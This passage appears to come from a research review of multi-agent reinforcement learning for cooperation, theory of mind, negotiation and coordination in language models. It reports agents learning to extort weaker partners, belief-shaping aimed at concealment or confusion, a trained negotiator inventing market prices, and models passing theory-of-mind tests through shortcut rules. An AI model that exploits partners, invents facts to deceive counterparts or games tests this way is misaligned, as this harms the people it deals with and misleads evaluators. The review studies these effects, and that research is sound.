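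### How mutual extortion can turn into cooperation

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained agents that, like the shaper, observed a partner over several episodes. These agents learned to extort naive learners, but when two of the extorters trained against each other, both became cooperative.

This is probably because extorters give each other a reason to cooperate. Against the extorter in the example above, a player gives up 1 point with each cooperative move and gets back 2 × 5/7, or 1.43, on average. When two extorters play each other, each therefore earns more by cooperating more, and its updates move it in that direction.

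The agents learned to cooperate only when the group included naive learners. The naive learners gave the other agents a reason to learn extortion, which requires some cooperation, instead of simply defecting. A group made up only of learning-aware agents never got out of mutual defection.

Meulemans and colleagues think this also explains LOLA's success. A LOLA agent predicts its partner's policy after a few naive learning steps. With a lookahead of one or two steps, the predicted partner still resembles another extorter, and the agents learn to cooperate. When the researchers had the agents predict 20 steps ahead, the predicted partner had changed enough to be worth extorting, so each agent tried to extort the other and both scored poorly.

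Extortion plays a similar temporary role in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations of evolving populations, where players copy successful strategies. When they excluded extortionate strategies, average payoffs fell at every population size, and large populations hardly ever reached cooperation.

### Variety in place of a learning rule

Meulemans and colleagues still needed separate fast-learning and slow-learning agents. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removed that division. Its agents played 100-round games with the payoffs from the extortion example. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of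 partner they had.

Weis and colleagues tested each stage of their explanation separately. They first trained an agent only against random strategies. It learned to work out its partner's habits during a game and switch to the best response. Its weights didn't change while it played, so it was adapting through its memory of earlier rounds, much as a language model adapts to its prompt.

They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. Because the frozen agent moved towards whatever earned it the most reward, the new agent learned to extort it by making cooperation just rewarding enough. Finally, they trained two such extorters against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within a game, and the weight updates reinforced this change from game to game.

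In the full training mix, these steps happen together. The random strategies force the agents to keep adapting, which leaves them open to extortion by other learners, and the mutual extortion then gives way to cooperation. The agents could still defect when it benefited them, and partway through training they mostly did so once they had recognised a fixed strategy that didn't reciprocate.

Two changes to the training each led to mutual defection. In one, Weis and colleagues told the agent at the start whether it faced another learner or a fixed strategy, and gave it the strategy's five probabilities. It then had no need to infer anything from its partner's moves, so it didn't develop the adaptability that others could shape. In the other, they removed the random strategies, so the learners met only each other. (For one of their two training methods, this also meant replacing pre-training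 on games between random strategies with random moves, so two things changed at once.)

The agents in these experiments were trained in the ordinary way for their own reward, which had made Piche and colleagues' models greedy. The partners may explain the difference. When Piche and colleagues removed Advantage Alignment but kept earlier versions of the model as opponents, their models still became greedy, but those earlier versions probably behave much more alike than strategies drawn at random.

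The method wasn't fully reliable even in this simple game. With A2C, a standard RL algorithm, some pairs of extorters began to cooperate but later went back to defecting. Weis and colleagues' algorithm, which simulates 15 rounds ahead before each move, was steadier.

### The step to language models

Weis and colleagues used small recurrent networks with a memory of 128 numbers and a choice of two moves. The researchers suggest that the same training would work for large models, because these already adapt to what they read and have learned from varied data. Later experiments on language models test only parts of this conjecture.

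In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) come closest in the variety of opponents. They trained Qwen3-4B on series of three games against the same opponent, drawn from a pool of fixed strategies. The model wrote notes after each game to use in the next, and it was rewarded for improving from game to game. In Tic-Tac-Toe, it succeeded against a search program 67.2% of the time, compared with 21.9% after plain GRPO. In Kuhn Poker, it did no better than a model trained with another RL method that didn't train across games.

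A model trained only against the search program did slightly better against that program, but the one trained on the varied pool improved faster against a stronger version. Its draw rate against the stronger version rose from 81.2% in the first game to 100% by the last. However, Yang and colleagues generally count a game as a success if the model has succeeded in that game or any earlier one in the series. By that measure, three independent attempts at 81.2% would give 99.3% even if the model didn't adapt. The games were also zero-sum and the opponents never learned, so the experiment couldn't show extortion turning into cooperation.

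Researchers disagree about whether models infer much about a partner. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that agents that learn from play to predict what others will do, and respond well to those predictions, should approach an equilibrium in endlessly repeated games. The proof assumes that models update their beliefs sensibly as evidence comes in, and even then the equilibrium might be mutual defection.

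*Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) questions whether language models update their beliefs about partners. In its repeated public goods game, a longer history helped the models mainly when it contained a clear trend. When the researchers removed the trend, most of the advantage disappeared. Extending a trend may be enough to predict a partner that learns steadily, but it would fail with one that changes direction in response to what the model just did.

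In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested the question more directly, using opponents whose beliefs they could read. In each of 50 rounds of hide-and-seek, the seeker gained a point by choosing the same place as the hider and lost one otherwise. The opponents were programs that learned the model's habits as they played, and the more sophisticated ones also reasoned about how the model was learning. Against one of these, untrained Qwen2.5-7B lost an average of 13.5 points a match as seeker and 14.4 as hider. After SFT on good moves, it gained an average of 2.3 points as seeker and lost 1.2 as hider.

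The model's predictions were much worse than its play. Xie and colleagues compared a fine-tuned version's estimates of the opponent's next move with the true probabilities on six recorded matches. The mean squared error was 0.131, down from 0.168 before training, but always answering 50% would have given 0.052. Training directly on the true probabilities reduced the error to 0.010 on a larger set of matches, as long as the prompt described the opponent's type and settings. On new matches, removing that description raised the error from 0.012 to 0.052. Omitting the description from half the training examples helped, though not against every opponent.

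GPT-5.4 had a similar weakness. Its estimates of the opponent's beliefs were less accurate than a constant answer of 50%. When Xie and colleagues gave it the correct beliefs, it chose the best action 96.3% of the time, up from 66.7%. It could use an accurate picture of a learning opponent but had trouble forming one. Weis and colleagues' explanation starts with agents forming that picture.

### What each route assumes

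Explicit modelling works only as well as its assumptions about the partner. LOLA needs the partner's learning rule and its weights, or good estimates of those weights. Advantage Alignment assumes less, mainly that the partner learns to choose actions that bring it higher reward. An agent trained with ShapeLLM can learn from experience how its partner learns, but only during training with a partner that keeps updating.

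Training with varied partners doesn't assume a particular learning rule, but it does assume that the training partners resemble those the agent will meet, that those partners adapt during the interaction, and that the agent has time to find out how they adapt. A game of 100 rounds allows plenty of experiments, while the chair sale might be over in ten messages. Variety is also harder to produce in conversation. Five random numbers define a partner in the prisoner's dilemma, but a negotiator that chose its words at random would produce nonsense. Developers would have to combine different models, goals and prompts, and nobody knows how much variety would be enough.

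For now, explicitly modelling how partners learn has better evidence in language models, since Advantage Alignment has produced reciprocity in one family of them. Training with varied partners may be more practical if the conjecture holds, because it needs only ordinary RL and a good collection of partners.

### Manipulation and cooperation

Both routes teach an agent to influence what its partner learns, and the agent's reward determines how it uses that influence. With the same method, ShapeLLM left its partner with 0.10 points in one game and 3.96 in another. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) explicitly builds this into its design. Its agents shape what others believe, and their reward determines whether they do so to cooperate, conceal or confuse.

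The partner's abilities also matter. Meulemans and colleagues' agents cooperated with one another and extorted naive learners, without being told which was which. Extortion doesn't always leave its victim worse off. In a game about harvesting apples and cleaning a polluted river, the naive learners did more of the cleaning but still earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, ShapeLLM's partner earned a tenth of what it would have earned from mutual defection. A developer who tested such agents only with equally capable partners would see them cooperate, and could miss that they exploit weaker ones.

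## Whether the skill carries over to new tasks and partners

No training run can include every partner and situation an agent will meet, so a trained agent is useful with new partners only if its skill carries over. Results so far are mixed. MAPoRL's teams learned to discuss language questions and then did better in mathematics too. The players trained by He and colleagues improved much less on held-out games than on practised ones, and their lies worked no better than before on a new opponent.

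### False-belief questions

The simplest attempts to train social inference use stories. A common test of theory of mind is the false-belief question. In the classic version, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Where will Sally look for it? Sally didn't see the move, so the answer is the basket. This is a first-order question, about what one person believes. A second-order question is about what one person thinks another believes, such as where Anne thinks Sally will look. HiToM has questions up to the fourth order.

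Each question has one right answer, so a program can score the responses and models can be trained with ordinary single-agent RL. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models on 2,000 questions in HiToM's style, up to the third order, and 1,200 from ExploreToM, which has more varied stories. A model with 7 billion weights improved from 40.7% to 84.5% on HiToM, where GPT-4o scored 69.0%. It also improved from 17.8% to 94.5% on 600 fourth-order questions, which its training did not include, and from 54.9% to 81.1% on ToMi, another set of stories about moved objects. RL did not improve the models' school mathematics, so better general reasoning probably doesn't explain the gains.

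But SFT on the answers alone, without reasoning, brought the same model to 86.5% on HiToM. Smaller models also learned to answer correctly with hardly any reasoning. One with 1.5 billion parameters went from 40.7% to 79.2% as its replies became 88% shorter. Lu and colleagues concluded that models may be able to pass these tests without working through what each character believes.

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, changed the structure of the test. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with RL on each of the seven possible combinations of HiToM, ExploreToM and FANToM, using 900 questions from each set. They held out OpenToM, which has longer stories and asks, for example, whether a character thinks a container has become fuller. They also held out FANToM's list questions, which ask for everyone in a conversation who knows a certain fact. These are the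 percentages of right answers for five of the models:

| Training | HiToM | FANToM, false beliefs | OpenToM (held out) | FANToM lists (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4 | 27.0 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| HiToM | 82.9 | 18.5 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| FANToM | 41.7 | 91.5 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| ExploreToM | 37.1 | 14.5 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| All three | 81.2 | 92.0 | 59.4 | 41.8 |

Training on HiToM nearly doubled the HiToM score, and training on FANToM more than tripled the score on its false-belief questions. Training on ExploreToM raised the ExploreToM score from 57.5% to 85.1%. None of this training improved scores on the held-out sets much. The list questions are about the same kind of conversation as the false-belief questions, so a model that kept track of who knew what should have been able to answer both. In a later version of the study, *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* (2026),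 Sarangi and Salam report that some held-out scores improved, but the gains appeared unpredictably during training and did not extend to other held-out tests.

### A rule that passes the test

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found a likely reason for the difference. Many HiToM questions have the form "Where does Sally think Anne thinks the marble is?" A model can ignore everyone except the first person named and answer with the marble's location when that person left. This rule correctly answers 95% of HiToM questions, and 99% of the third- and fourth-order ones.

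The rule isn't theory of mind. Suppose Anne leaves while the marble is in a drawer, and Sally then moves it to the basket and leaves too. Sally knows that Anne last saw it in the drawer, so the right answer is the drawer, but the rule gives the basket.

A shortcut like this would explain an odd result in both studies. Harder questions ought to get lower scores, but Sarangi and Salam's HiToM model got 73.3% of first-order questions right and 94.2% of fourth-order ones. Lu and colleagues' best RL model also did better on fourth-order questions than on HiToM as a whole. Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts in ToMi, ExploreToM and FANToM as well, so all of Lu and colleagues' theory-of-mind tests had the weakness. Both studies can therefore be right. RL raised scores wherever the training and test questions had a similar structure, and the gains disappeared when Sarangi and Salam changed it. (Lu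 and colleagues' largest model may have learned more than a rule, since its written reasoning helped GPT-4o-mini answer even with the conclusion deleted.)

Zhong and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on OpenToM, where they had found no shortcuts:

| Test | Untrained | SFT | RL with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM | 46.4 | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| OpenToM second-order, after training on first-order only | 45.7 | 65.3 | 74.3 |
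| ExploreToM | 62.0 | 63.5 | 71.0 |
| ToMATO, a set of conversations | 67.5 | 56.8 | 70.4 |

With better data, gains from RL carried over to new tests, while gains from SFT mostly didn't. ToMATO provides the clearest evidence because ExploreToM also has shortcuts, but RL improved the ToMATO score by only 2.9 points. When Zhong and colleagues changed a few words in OpenToM's stories to reverse the right answer, such as "like" to "dislike", accuracy fell by 17.1 points after SFT and 7.9 after RL. So RL can teach a model to make inferences about characters in unfamiliar stories, though the improvement on a new test may be small.

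### Predicting a partner and acting on the prediction

A negotiator also has to use what it infers. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue that most theory-of-mind tests are broken. They call the ability to predict others literal theory of mind and the ability to adapt to them functional theory of mind. They measured both with rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that played the same move in all 100 rounds, so a player that noticed this could win nearly every time.

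A win scored 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The table shows how often each player correctly predicted the opponent's move, how many points per round it fell short of perfect play, and what that shortfall would have been if it had always played the best reply to its prediction. Choosing at random falls short by 1 point per round.

| Player | Correct predictions | Actual shortfall | Shortfall if it had used its predictions |
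|---|---|---|---|
| Simple counting program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled to 32B | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama-2 predicted that its opponent would play rock but still chose its own moves almost at random. Predicting another "rock" after a long run of them is ordinary text continuation, but beating it also requires choosing paper. Llama-3 70B fell short by 0.24 points a round even when the prompt included the opponent's next move.

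By contrast, the DeepSeek model, which had learned to reason before answering, played very well against the fixed opponent but often predicted that opponent's move wrongly when asked. Against a tit-for-tat-style opponent, it fell short by 0.91. All these models are old, but the results show that a high score on one ability doesn't guarantee a high score on the other.

Newer models still have trouble with both. In *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), agents share a simulated house, but each can enter only some rooms and send a few messages. For example, one agent might need a teammate to know that a bowl is on a table the teammate can't see. On the hard tasks, seven leading models correctly answered an average of 45% of questions about what their teammates knew, but none completed any task in all three attempts. Gemini Pro, the best of them by average success, completed 6.7% of its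 attempts. In most of the failures that Juneja and colleagues examined, agents withheld information, messaged the wrong teammate or ignored a teammate's limits.

The hard tasks exaggerate the gap because a program designed them using tasks that leading models had failed. On the standard tasks, Gemini Pro completed 39.2% of attempts but answered only 27.5% of the questions. In Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek games, GPT-5.4 likewise chose well when given its opponent's beliefs but was poor at inferring them. A test of social competence therefore has to measure inference and action separately.

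Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, tried to train the two together. They had a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights write down what the other side wanted, choose its own move, and predict the reply. For example, a model buying a chair might write that the seller needs an empty warehouse, offer $45 with pickup by truck on Thursday, and predict a counteroffer of $50.

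Asking the untrained model to write down what the other side wanted and what it would do next lowered the model's average score over four kinds of negotiation from 0.454 to 0.353, on a scale from 0 to 1. SFT on GPT-5.2's moves raised the score to 0.500, and SFT on its moves together with its written inferences and predictions raised it to 0.546. Before training, the model identified the other side's preferences 62% of the time but predicted the other side's next action only 54% of the time. Training raised the accuracy of these action predictions by about 30 percentage points.

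Across the trained models, those that predicted replies better also negotiated better, while accuracy about preferences made little difference. This makes sense because the seller's next reply depends on the offer as well as on what the seller wants. But this is only a correlation, and a model that makes clear, firm offers may also get more predictable replies.

### Six kinds of negotiation

The main part of Hua and colleagues' project, SocialRL, tested whether practice in one kind of negotiation helps in another. They trained a separate copy of the 4-billion-weight model in each of six:

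- Deal-or-No-Deal, where two players divide books, hats and balls that they value differently
- CaSiNo, where two campers divide food, water and firewood
- Craigslist, where a buyer and seller agree a price for a second-hand item
- Job Interview, which covers salary, holidays and three other terms
- Calendar, where an agent arranges a meeting with somebody who prefers different times
- Marketplace, another price negotiation with a different interface and different counterparts

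The reward depended only on the final agreement. In Marketplace, if a seller would accept $40 for a chair and the buyer would pay up to $60, a price of $45 gives the buyer a reward of (60 − 45)/(60 − 40) = 0.75. Four of the specialists trained with RL alone. The two price specialists began with SFT, because the untrained model almost never opened with a low offer for RL to reward.

The specialists averaged 0.619 on their own tasks, up from 0.389 for the untrained model and close to GPT-5.2's 0.613, though GPT-5.5 scored 0.708. Hua and colleagues then tested each specialist on all six tasks. These are the changes from the untrained model's score, in hundredths, with each specialist's own task in bold:

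| Trained on | Deal-or-No-Deal | CaSiNo | Craigslist | Job Interview | Calendar | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-or-No-Deal | **+7.3** | +1.5 | −3.6 | +0.2 | +6.9 | −2.4 |
| CaSiNo | +1.4 | **+2.7** | −0.9 | −1.6 | +3.0 | −0.6 |
| Craigslist | −1.9 | +1.8 | **+26.5** | −3.2 | −3.5 | +31.7 |
| Job Interview | +2.7 | +3.5 | +1.0 | **+11.5** | +7.2 | −1.3 |
| Calendar | +2.4 | −0.2 | −15.1 | −16.8 | **+23.9** | −0.2 |
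| Marketplace | −2.5 | −1.2 | +18.4 | −10.8 | −3.3 | **+66.4** |

Training on either of the two price negotiations greatly improved the model's performance on the other. Of the remaining 28 effects on tasks the model hadn't trained on, only 11 were gains, and the average was a loss of 1.3. Training on Job Interview was the most broadly useful, perhaps because its five terms gave the model practice in conceding what mattered little to it. Training on Calendar made the model much worse at Craigslist and Job Interview.

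The specialists' behaviour suggests why skill carried over between the price tasks. The untrained Craigslist buyer opened below its own target price in 3% of games and mentioned that target in more than half its messages. For an item listed at $275, with a target of $209, it opened at $209 and paid $275, while the trained buyer opened at $150 and paid $190. In Marketplace, too, the model learned to open low and stop revealing its limit. These habits help in any price negotiation but are much less useful for choosing a meeting time. The trained Craigslist buyer also learned to cite market prices, some of which it made up.

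Hua and colleagues then tried to combine the specialists' skills in one model, first by training it with RL on one task after another. They used the table to choose the order, putting Calendar first so that later training could repair the damage. This model averaged 0.627, slightly above the separate specialists. A random order gave about 0.58, and a deliberately bad order gave 0.562. The margins of error come from repeated tests, not repeated training runs, so some of the difference between orders may be luck.

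The second method took much less compute. A single model negotiated and learned to match the probabilities that the specialist for each task assigned to the tokens the model had written. After 60 updates, the model averaged 0.597.

Merging can give one small model several bargaining skills, but most of these tests were on tasks it had practised. The cheaper method left CaSiNo out of the merging stage, and practice on the other five tasks didn't help there. The score went from 0.502 to 0.478, a drop within the usual variation between tests. Even the CaSiNo specialist reached only 0.503, so it would have been better to hold out a task where training makes a bigger difference.

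### Conventions that strangers can't follow

Even when the task stays the same, a new partner may not know what an agent's actions mean. Suppose one agent has to leave a file in one of ten folders, and a second agent has to choose a folder to look in. They can't communicate, and they score a point if they choose the same folder. At the start of training they seldom match, but if they match on folder D, the update makes both more likely to choose D. Each agent's preference for D then makes D a better choice for the other, until they both always choose it. Another pair may settle on folder G in the same way.

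Both pairs score perfectly in training, but an agent from the first pair always fails with an agent from the second. If many pairs were trained separately, agents from different pairs would choose the same folder about one time in ten. The reward doesn't favour a folder that a new partner would guess, such as one named "Shared". Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates followed a similar convention when they stayed silent and voted out whoever spoke.

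Researchers call working with unseen partners ad hoc teamwork. According to *CooT* (2025), agents in the stricter version, zero-shot coordination, can't adapt to a partner during the interaction. CooT's own method allows some adaptation by using a network that learns from a few interactions with the new partner.

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models coordinate with strangers in very simple settings, each designed to isolate one difficulty. Even leading models struggled, although sharing a language and many human habits might seem to give them an advantage. They often misunderstood the coordination problem or reasoned poorly about what their partner believed, and they made little use of meaningful names.

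*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports much better results in two more complicated games, the kitchen game Overcooked V2 and the card game Yokai. The researchers told off-the-shelf coding agents to aim for high scores with partners they had never met. The agents got feedback only from self-play, yet set new records with unseen partners in both games. Ordinary self-play rewards a private convention as much as an obvious one, so the explicit goal may explain much of the difference. But the study tested existing models, so it doesn't show that social training would help.

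People are the most important unfamiliar partners, but few of the trained language models described so far have played with them. The main exception is MaKTO, which played 20 games against expert Werewolf teams, but those games tested it as an opponent. People can also agree on conventions before they start, which the usual definition of zero-shot coordination leaves out. A realistic test should sometimes let people and agents talk first, since an office worker could tell an agent which folder to use.

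### What a convincing test needs

A test of transfer should use partners that played no part in training, preferably from several developers and including people. Copies of the trained model are unsuitable because they share its conventions. The partners should also differ enough to require different policies. Riemer and colleagues suggest checking this by taking the best policy against one partner and measuring how far it falls short of the best policy against another. For example, always playing paper is the best policy against an opponent who always plays rock, but it ties with paper and loses to scissors. Across the three fixed opponents, it scores an average of 1 point a round less than the best policy against each. If the shortfall is near zero, one policy suits every partner and the test can't show whether an agent adapts.

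Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* that success on new levels of a game doesn't show that a skill transfers to other games, where actions may have different meanings and the goal may change. By that standard, a new Craigslist listing is a new level and Job Interview is a new game. SocialRL's table is valuable because it reports results on new games. It also shows how misleading a single test could be, since someone who tested the Craigslist specialist only on Marketplace would conclude that bargaining transfers very well.

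The third requirement is a control for general reasoning. Training on SPIRAL's games improved mathematics scores, but so did training on mathematics, and a model that reasons better might also negotiate better without understanding its partner more. A second copy of the model should get the same amount of RL on problems that involve no other agent. If both copies improve equally with new partners, the social training has no added benefit over the control.

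A further check is to replace the partner's replies with replies recorded from a different conversation. An agent that relies on a routine, such as opening low and holding firm, would do about as well as before, while one that responds to its partner should do worse because the replies no longer depend on what it said.
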